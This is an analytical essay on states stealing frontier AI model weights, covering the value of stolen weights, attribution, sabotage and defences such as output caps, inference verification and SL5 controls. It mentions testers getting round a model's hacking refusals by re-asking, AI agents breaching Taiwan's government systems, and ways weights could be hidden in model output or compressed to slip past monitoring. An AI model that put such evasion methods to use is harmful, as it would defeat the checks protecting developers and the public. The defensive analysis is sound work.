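Washington had imposed few penalties when the proposal appeared. According to Just Security, companies that had successfully copied American models faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. The Commerce Department had put another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's armed forces, not for copying models. In January 2026 the government had eased its review of some advanced chip exports to China. It had also suspended until November 2026 a rule automatically extending Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries. Without that rule, some listed companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

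The same tools could punish the theft of weights. Export controls and cloud restrictions would be especially suitable because they limit the thief's access to chips for running the model. But the proposal also shows why a government might not use them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths itself. A thief that knows this will take the threat of punishment less seriously. It will also notice if Washington lets large, well-documented copying campaigns go unpunished, although a government might treat the theft of a whole model more seriously.

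### AI agents and the evidence against a thief

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI agents are making Chinese operations harder to trace and punish. His main example is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, which the Israeli security firm Dream described as nearly autonomous. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

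Part of the problem is that, according to Lee, the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can see and report misuse of the models they host. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

AI agents may also remove some of the clues investigators depend on. FireEye's attributions drew on working hours, language settings in the code, reused tools and human mistakes. An agent can work around the clock and write new tools for each target. A state could also tell it to imitate another country's hackers, which would make false clues easier to plant.

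Investigators will still have other evidence, because attackers need servers and paid staff, and a theft can be checked against who had a motive. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese contractor had used for scanning and hiding its traffic, and linked the contractor to clients including the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. But the group had been operating since May 2018. Attribution after eight years would come much too late to matter to a thief that needs only a year or two of use from a stolen model.

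### When a theft looks like preparation for sabotage

Apart from deliberate punishment, a theft can also cause a conflict that neither side wants. An intruder who can copy weights from a data centre may also be able to delete them, alter them or shut down the machines. Security staff who discover the intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is theft or sabotage. In several of the intrusions that FireEye described in 2015 and 2016, the hackers installed back doors and collected passwords but FireEye did not see them take any data, and preparation for sabotage could look much the same.

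The record so far suggests that cyberattacks carry a fairly low risk of escalation. When *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* appeared, no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with armed force. Hacking had sometimes reduced the danger. In June 2019 President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation instead. Survey research also found that Americans were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects.

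The article warns that this may not hold in an acute crisis. Cyberattacks work best as a surprise, so states are tempted to use them early if they think war is coming. A government that discovers an intruder then has reason to suspect that an attack has begun. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into its military networks through Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

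The risk of a misunderstanding adds to the expected cost of a theft, even if the victim would not have punished the theft itself. The added cost could be large even if a conflict is unlikely. In the units of the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conflict that costs the thief 100,000 adds 100 to the expected cost, twice the expected penalty of 50 in that example. Like other diplomatic costs, this risk is most likely to prevent a theft when political leaders control the operation closely, though they might only postpone it until the crisis has passed.

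Better communication would reduce the danger, but the United States and China have struggled to maintain it. Segal writes that the two countries agreed at their 2015 summit to create a cyber expert group, but it met only once, in May 2016. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, but the PLA did not reciprocate. China also cancelled a military dialogue on cyber issues to protest the charges against the five PLA officers. Punishing one theft can thus make the next intrusion more likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

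## What stolen weights would add to a state's power

A state weighs V, the added value of the weights, against the money, tools and diplomatic risk involved in stealing them. V is the hardest of the decision rule's six quantities to estimate, and informed people disagree about whether it amounts to an advantage of a few months or several years.

### The gain over the best other route

V is only the value the weights would add beyond the state's best alternative, such as a free open-weight model. Suppose a stolen model would be worth $500 million to a state over its useful life, and the best free model would be worth $450 million. V is then $50 million, and the state should not spend more than that even on a theft certain to succeed.

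The other routes keep improving, so much of V drains away with time. Suppose the stolen model is L months ahead of the state's best alternative on the day of the theft, and the alternatives gain a month's worth of progress every month. The lead then shrinks to zero after L months. The state gets nothing from it during the m months it needs to get the copy running. Adding up what is left of the lead after that gives the area of a triangle, (L − m)²/2, and so:

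V = uk(L − m)²/2 + F

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The lead over the state's best alternative at the time of the theft, in months |
| m | The months the state needs to get the copy running |
| k | What it is worth to have a model one month better for one month |
| u | The share of the intended use for which the state has enough chips |
| F | Gains that outlast the lead, such as secrets collected or research done with the model |

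This is a simplification because real progress comes in jumps and some abilities matter far more than others. But it shows why the length of the lead is important. Doubling the lead more than quadruples the first term, while doubling the state's chips at most doubles that term.

V is also roughly the most a defender can achieve by stopping a theft, because the state still has its next-best route. If V is small, the state is easy to deter, but deterring it doesn't protect much.

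### What a government could do with a copy

The simplest gain is that the state avoids development work. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, argues that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included (interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). This saving counts towards V only if the state would otherwise have trained such a model itself. A state that would otherwise have downloaded a free model saves no training costs and gains only the difference in quality between the two models.

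A stolen copy also gives a state's military and intelligence services a model that nobody else can monitor or restrict. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that the Chinese military already uses American open models and would probably use stolen ones too. It predicts that a stolen model would help hackers write malware that escapes detection, find unknown software flaws and attack American infrastructure.

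Open-weight models offer the same privacy, though, and their safeguards are not much of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got round this by asking again a few times. The military gain from a theft is therefore mostly the stolen model's advantage in ability over open-weight models.

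The exception is a state that wants to study the model itself. Suppose a rival's ministries and arms manufacturers rely on a particular model. With a copy, a state could look for inputs that make it fail or reveal confidential information, and test as many as it liked without the developer noticing. A free model wouldn't be a substitute, because the state wants to learn about the system its rival uses. The gain would last until the rival replaced the model, or longer if its successors shared its weaknesses. Nobody seems to have estimated how large this gain would be.

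### How long the lead lasts

The low estimate of V comes from *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights but doubts they have much financial value. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer gains only that much time. A thief with few chips could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to the stolen model, and the weights reveal little about how the developer made them.

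Nevo's estimate is much higher. Asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one obsolete, Nevo said that newer models would matter in a strategic competition, but that theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise".

The two estimates use different comparisons. A country with no serious AI industry might well need years to build a frontier model alone, but it can download an open-weight model that is months behind the frontier, so stolen weights would put it ahead by months rather than years. Nevo's figure fits V only if open-weight models fall much further behind or lack some ability that the state particularly wants.

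Nevo worries more about misuse, and argues that successor models make little difference there, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one. That is true, but V should be measured against open-weight models rather than the developer's next model. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, the thief's advantage ends, because the state could get that ability without stealing.

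The size of the open-weight gap therefore matters a great deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it on 3 December using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

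Other comparisons cover different abilities. The research group Epoch AI used its general index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare open and closed models from January 2026 onwards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. AISI tested hacking skills, and so did Barry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

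| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap is wider in hacking, which intelligence services probably care about most. The overall gap may also be wider than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not.

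Some invented figures show what these gaps could mean. Suppose a one-month lead is worth $10 million a month, the state has all the chips it needs, and it takes a month to get the copy running. Leaving F aside, a three-month lead is worth $20 million, a seven-month lead $180 million and a twelve-month lead about $600 million. With a 30% chance of success, and before allowing for exposed tools or punishment, the state could spend up to $6 million for the three-month lead, which is below RAND's $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation, and up to $54 million for the seven-month lead, which is well above it.

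The advantage from stealing a model can disappear within months. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached its score in early June. A state that stole it then would have had, for at most five months, a better model than anyone could download, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, became freely available on 4 November. By December, Anthropic was two versions ahead of Fable 5.

A state's best alternative to stolen weights is sometimes a domestic company's unpublished model rather than an open-weight one. In that case, stolen weights would give it an even shorter lead. But states cannot count on companies continuing to publish their best weights, and a state that expects them to stop will value its own copy more.

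### Chips to run the model

A stolen model is of little use without chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, used the count to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

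SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Chinese site. Cottier and Bye expect that site to stay far behind until at least 2028, and they found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed its computing power. The difference in total supply is larger, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

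How much this lowers V depends on what the state wants to do. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of four terabytes, an invented but plausible size, would fill about 50 of them. 81,000 H100s could therefore hold around 1,600 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. That is plenty for hacking, code-breaking and weapons research, so u is close to 1 for those uses. A state that wanted the model for its whole economy would get only a small part of the benefit, because 1,600 copies could not serve a country of 1.4 billion people.

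A state can also rent chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) that foreign clouds would give China the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But running stolen weights on a foreign company's machines would risk exposing the theft, so it would be safer to rent chips for ordinary work and run the stolen model on domestic ones. The forecast is also from October, before Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*.

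A state short of chips could also shrink the stolen model. The Cipher Brief notes that DeepSeek used distillation to transfer the reasoning ability of its large R1 model to smaller, cheaper ones, and predicts that Chinese developers would do the same with a stolen model. The smaller models would lose some ability but need far fewer chips.

Chip controls lower V by limiting how widely a state can use a stolen model, but they also raise it by slowing the state's own developers, which increases the lead it would gain by stealing. The first effect probably matters more for a ministry that wants to serve millions of people. An intelligence agency needs only a few thousand chips, so the controls may make theft more attractive to it.

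### Missing know-how

According to Banerjee, stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little about the methods and data that produced it. A thief can run the model and train it further for particular jobs but cannot easily build the next one. To stay at the frontier, the state has to steal again a few months later, paying for another operation and risking more of its tools. Banerjee adds that the developer might improve its security so much after a first theft that the attacker would get only one chance, but that many chances would not be surprising either.

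A state that steals a model's weights might also learn how the model was made. If a developer trains a model on its internal documents, a thief might get the model to describe the company's research methods. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that current models contain such material. Banerjee also raises the simpler possibility that intruders who reach the weights have probably taken many of the company's research secrets on the way. In that case, counting only the weights would understate what the state gains.

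### Unreleased models that speed up research

Both the low and the high estimates of V are higher for a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. The Cipher Brief considers these models the greater danger to American interests. Banerjee, otherwise sceptical, imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 to make its AI research five times faster. A country that stole the model could also speed up its own research, and would find it much easier to leapfrog its rivals.

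The open-weight gap is a poor guide to the lead a thief would gain from such a model, because it is measured from a closed model's public release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who takes it at the start of that period has a six-month lead instead of a three-month one. In the earlier example, that raises its value from $20 million to $125 million. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, have no release date. Outsiders also cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the cheapest alternative to theft is unavailable.

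AI now does enough research for this to matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude leads. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rise is too large for the rating method alone to explain.

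Leading a quarter of the work does not make progress a quarter faster, because researchers also need chips for experiments and have to wait for results however quickly they write code. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April, discusses Anthropic's view that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the company had observed. Redwood took this to mean about 40-fold, but guessed that making researchers five times faster would be enough. A stolen research model could become extremely valuable soon if Redwood is right, but would first have to be far better than the models of early 2026 if Anthropic is right.

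The state's gain also depends on how much help it already gets from other models. Suppose its researchers progress 1.2 times as fast as usual with the best free model and 1.5 times as fast with a stolen one. Ten months with the stolen model would then give them three more months' worth of usual progress than the free model would. They would keep that progress after the stolen model became obsolete, so the gain belongs in F. A state with few chips would gain less because it could not test its researchers' extra ideas as quickly.

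### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Nobody has measured what a state gained by stealing an AI model, but there is one unusually good study of industrial spying. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines what East Germany gained from its informants in the West between 1970 and 1989.

Glitz and Meyersson's main source was a surviving database of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of an earlier version of their paper, describes the method. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its arrival date, its source's code name and keywords for its content. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each piece to an industry. Computers and electronics received the most. They then tested whether industries that received more information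 for their size caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The benefit came mostly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information and was particularly large in industries already close to the West German frontier.

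The Stasi may have targeted industries that were going to catch up anyway. The earlier version partly addressed this by allowing for research spending and trade, and the result stayed about the same. However, the estimate changed between versions. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, cites 10.3% from the 2017 paper, along with a 41% productivity gain in electronics. It also cites a return of more than 500 to 1, from an €11 million programme that produced €5.8 billion. That ratio is high mainly because the spying cost so little. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* puts the 2017 estimate at an extra 0.3% of income a year when spread over the whole economy.

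The spying also came nowhere near closing the productivity gap. ITIF puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's, so East Germany had reached about 28% of the western level. Without the spying, that figure would have been 13.3% lower, or about 24%, which means two decades of successful espionage added about four percentage points.

Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge that East Germany had a planned economy and faced heavy trade embargoes, and that spying has changed since. But they think stolen information may still raise productivity in much the same way, especially in strongly centralised states such as China and Russia. The embargoes make the case more relevant, because spying is worth most when a state cannot get technology legally, and a state that cannot buy the best chips is in a similar position.

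The finding about a few high-quality items probably applies best to model weights. It suggests a single well-chosen theft could be worth more than years of routine collection, which would justify an expensive operation against one frontier model.

The finding that gains were larger near the frontier is harder to apply to stolen weights. East German engineers had to understand a stolen design before they could use it, so skilled industries benefited most. Weights work without anyone understanding them, and a state with a strong AI industry already has a good alternative, which lowers V. The finding fits stolen research methods much better, since only a state that trains large models itself can use those methods. East Germany also received information continuously over 20 years, whereas one set of weights arrives once and soon goes out of date.

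### Distillation

States already seem to use distillation more than any other alternative to stealing weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

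The companies reach the models through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide who and where the customers are. They spread their requests over many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say it makes development considerably faster and less expensive, but don't estimate by how much. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of data obtained this way. American security agencies have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copied, so "core" may overstate distillation's role, but the advisory specifies which models each company used.

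One of its examples shows the effect on V. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the model was 95 days behind the closed frontier. A state that wanted Fable 5's abilities could therefore get a good part of them within months by downloading a Chinese model instead of stealing the weights.

If distillation helps keep the open-weight gap small, stopping it will widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they receive. In Parekh's illustration of the November restrictions, the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine. In the invented example, increasing the lead from four months to nine raises V from $45 million to $320 million. Blocking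 distillation and adopting the penalties that Just Security proposed for it may still be right, but a developer that blocks distillation without also improving its weight security makes theft more worthwhile. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its August risk report.

A stolen model would be ideal for distillation. The thief could ask it any number of questions and see the reasoning that developers usually hide, with no account for the developer to shut down. So although distillation is an alternative to stealing weights, it also adds to the value of weights a state has already stolen.

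### Research insights and the people who know them

A state could also steal the methods and train its own models with them. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They warn that stealing these insights could compress years of AI progress into a shorter time.

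For a state that is short of chips, stolen training methods could be worth more than a set of weights. If its own methods are a year behind, stealing the current ones would help its training runs about as much as tripling its chips, and it could use them for every later model too. But it would need good researchers and enough chips to train a large model. A state without these would get more from finished weights.

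Insights are also harder to protect than weights, which are a large file on a few guarded servers. An important idea may fit on one page and sit on laptops and in chat messages, and dozens of people may remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which such ideas could leak. The experts they consulted rated those involving people, such as informants and careless conversation, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. According to The Cipher Brief, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of how the company designs its AI, and in 2024 the United States charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

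A state can recruit a researcher simply by offering a better job. Such an offer is legal, exposes no hacking tools and gives the other government little to punish, although the new employee cannot legally bring documents along. A secret informant who stays at the company is riskier but keeps supplying new ideas. An experienced researcher also has judgement about which experiments are worth trying, which stolen files would not contain. This knowledge also goes out of date, but more slowly than a model does.

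Both routes lower V for states that can train their own models, because those states can already get much of what the weights would give them. The routes also give them an alternative when weight security improves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth of five security levels for its weights and only the second for its insights. Against a state with a strong AI industry, that choice might mostly shift spying from the company's servers to its staff. The hardest protections for insights, such as restricting what researchers may discuss and where they may travel, would also slow the company's own research more than securing the weights would.

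### Sabotage of a rival's project

A state that mainly fears falling behind could instead slow its rival down through sabotage. If it is nine months behind, it can narrow the gap to three either by gaining six months or by delaying its rival by six. Sabotage would not help it find software flaws or design weapons, but it helps as much as theft if the state cares only about its relative position.

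Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In their framework, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power would disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so none would race for it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states will behave this way. There is no agreement on how much AI development would be too much, and a state may not be able to see how far its rival has got. Cyberattacks might only delay a rival, which can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. An attack could also lead to war.

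One of their arguments is that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A state in that position has less to fear from a rival's lead and so less reason to attack the rival's data centres. In a reply under the article, a commenter who is apparently one of the framework's creators writes that theft is arguably a form of sabotage itself, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

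In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less optimistic about restraint. Root models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against its rival, whatever the rival does. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the chance of a first strike makes the game less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they show how such a race could go wrong but not how likely that is.

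Sabotage probably lowers V only a little at present, because it is a poor substitute for most of what a state would do with a model. D would also be much higher, because the victim would find destruction harder to ignore than a copied file. That could change if a government believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. If good security had by then made the weights impossible to steal, and the government could neither distil the model nor learn the methods behind it, sabotage might be its only remaining option. Controls that stop files from leaving a data centre do little to keep the machines inside it running, so a developer worried about a frightened state has to protect both the weights and the machines.

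## How far defence can raise the cost

A developer can influence four terms in the decision rule: the chance of success (p), the marginal cost (C), the capability burn (B) and the chance that someone catches and identifies the thief (q).

| Measure | What it does | Main effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Cuts the machines that hold weights off from outside networks | Lowers p; raises C and B |
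| Limit on outgoing data | Caps how much can leave each day | Lowers p by making the theft slow |
| Checks on outgoing text | Confirms that answers really came from the model | Lowers p; raises q |
| Encrypting hardware | Keeps the weights unreadable outside the chip | Lowers p; raises C and B |
| Multi-person approval | Stops any one employee from moving or copying weights | Lowers p; raises C and q |
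| Staff vetting | Screens and monitors people with sensitive access | Lowers p; raises C and q |

### Isolation and limits on outgoing data

Few people who use a model need its weights, and Brundage points out that even most researchers at the company don't. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a small group of machines that answer queries but never release the weights themselves. The SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components*, part of a draft security standard for AI developers, calls such a group a weight enclave. Each enclave is in one building, runs only software the company has approved, and belongs to a larger company network that has no connection to the outside world.

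Intruders then can't get in through an office computer, as they normally would. Without an insider or tampered equipment, a state can only look for a flaw in the few programs that cross the boundary.

However, isolation makes it harder to move data. The Task Force's rule bars enclaves in different buildings from connecting directly over a network, so staff must carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. A company that spreads one training run over several sites exchanges enormous amounts of data between them, and the Task Force accepts that its rule might make such training impractical. The drives are also a new target for theft.

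Even an isolated model has to send out its answers, but the large size of the weights makes them slow to steal through that channel if the defender limits outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* calls for hardware that enforces a cap on outgoing data, so that the cap holds even when nobody has noticed the attack. In a hypothetical example, a four-terabyte model would take 40 days to leave under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, and 400 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

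How much this lowers p depends on how likely the security team is to notice the theft. If the team has a constant chance d of noticing it on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes n days is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 1%, a 40-day theft succeeds 67% of the time and a 400-day theft 2% of the time. If d is 0.1%, the 400-day theft succeeds 67% of the time.

A company with millions of customers cannot set a very low cap on outgoing data, because its servers may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. But text compresses extremely well, so compressing it would allow a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reducing the output of the most capable models further by having them give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

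Models that the company uses only for its own research are easier to protect in this way, because their users can wait and the models can finish much of their work inside the enclave, sending out only results. They are also the models a thief would value most. The Task Force has not yet decided how low the caps should be, and it warns that the method fails if a model's necessary output is not much smaller than its weights.

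### Checking that outgoing text came from the model

An intruder who controls the servers might hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check against this, based on how a language model selects each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, it should produce almost exactly the same text again.

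1. The company logs every prompt and answer along with its seed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of the logged answers and runs a trusted copy of the model over them.
3. For each token, the server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to choose it.
4. The security team investigates answers that contain too many unlikely tokens.

Even uncompromised machines do not always produce identical outputs, because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. In the experiments, however, these differences could change which token was chosen only about 2% of the time. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the stolen data within that variation.

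Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest model, it cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the unprotected amount, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, theft takes more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal it rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

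A delay that long would also destroy much of what the thief hoped to gain, even if nobody noticed the theft. In the earlier invented example, a seven-month lead was worth $180 million to a state that needed one month to get its copy running. If copying takes another 200 days, the lead is gone before the copy is running. The value of a twelve-month lead falls from about $600 million to just under $100 million.

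The check is cheap because a model can read a finished answer several times faster than it can write one, and the company needs to check only a sample. Checking 5% of its traffic at a fifth of the original cost per token would raise the company's running costs by 1%.

The 200-fold figure covers one theft route and rests on favourable assumptions: that the thief cannot walk out with a drive, use physical side channels, alter the logs, take over the checking server or predict which answers it will sample. Frontier models are also far larger than the ones in the experiment. Rinberg and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that thieves can also compress weights before sending them, which weakens any limit on outgoing data.

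Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that works after a theft, in which the developer hides a mark in the weights that identifies them as its own. They found that the method needs few resources and is reasonably robust, and it could strengthen the evidence against a thief. But the developer needs access to the stolen copy to check for the mark. It could get that access if a foreign company sold use of the model or published the weights, but is unlikely to if an intelligence service kept them on its own machines.

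### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted

Stored weights are easy to encrypt, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them at that moment. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by sealing off part of the processor so that neither the operating system nor the computer's owner can read what is inside. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and the key holder checks that record before releasing the decryption key. A white paper by Anthropic and Irregular describes how to build a whole AI service on this principle.

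Hardware protection for weights has improved. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips encrypted data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip but left the AI chip's memory and the direct links between AI chips unprotected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the next generation as protecting the weights in all three places.

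That still falls short of what SL5 would need. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* notes that the newer chips depend on the main processor to keep their memory isolated. Manufacturers also do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip, and nothing prevents an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey, finds that designers have been giving up resistance to physical attack to keep the hardware fast. The building's operator then has to provide that resistance with guards and locks.

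Some of the supporting software is at an even earlier stage. In September the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Where the hardware works, the attacker needs either physical access or a flaw in the chip itself, and using such a flaw would put a valuable capability at risk. But many developers buy the same chips, so one undiscovered flaw could expose them all.

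### Approval, vetting and the cheapest remaining route

If copying the weights takes two people's approval, a state has to recruit both. Suppose each employee decides independently, with a 20% chance of accepting an offer and a 30% chance of reporting it. If the state approaches two particular employees, it has a 4% chance of recruiting both and a 51% chance that at least one reports the offer. After a report, the state may lose its recruiters and its cover as well as its chance at the weights.

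Vetting is meant to reduce the number of employees a state could recruit. The Task Force proposes five levels of access, with requirements ranging from routine background checks at the lowest level to interviews with an employee's references and intensive monitoring at the highest. Only people at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone.

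Companies will find vetting and monitoring staff harder than buying equipment. They cannot investigate people as a government can, and SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* does not settle whether private vetting can ever be good enough. It also lists privacy law in California and Illinois as a possible obstacle to monitoring. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the Task Force, adds that many of the companies' key engineers are not American citizens and that the US clearance process is too slow for the industry.

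These weaknesses matter for every other measure, because a state will choose the route that suits it best. Suppose it could take the weights over the network for $5 million or through a recruited employee for $20 million, and the two routes are otherwise equally good. If the developer then hardens its network until that route costs $500 million, the state recruits the employee instead. C rises only to $20 million, and the other $480 million of added network cost has no effect on it.

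If better vetting raises the price of an insider to $80 million, but a tampered component from a supplier costs $50 million, C stops at $50 million because the attacker can use the cheaper route. The Task Force recommends that companies inspect components and buy from approved manufacturers. Thiergart doubts there is time to move the supply chain to the United States, so some dependence on foreign factories will remain.

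One forgotten copy of the weights can make a company's other defences ineffective. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops. While such a copy exists, p for the whole company is at least the chance of stealing the weights from that machine.

A cap on outgoing data avoids this problem better than most measures. It slows theft by a remote hacker, a bribed engineer or a tampered chip, as long as the data has to leave through the network. It does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so it works best with searches at the door and two-person approval.

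### Plans for stopping the strongest attackers

Developers now at or just below SL3 would need to change how they build and staff data centres to reach SL5. The most detailed public plan for this is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first published in March and updated in June. The Task Force is a non-profit group whose technical members include government specialists, data-centre companies and security engineers from frontier developers. Its draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to a catalogue of security controls the US government already uses.

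This first version concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as shielded buildings, new chip features and vetted staff. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though they would not have to run at that level all the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About*, describe the goal as being able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to.

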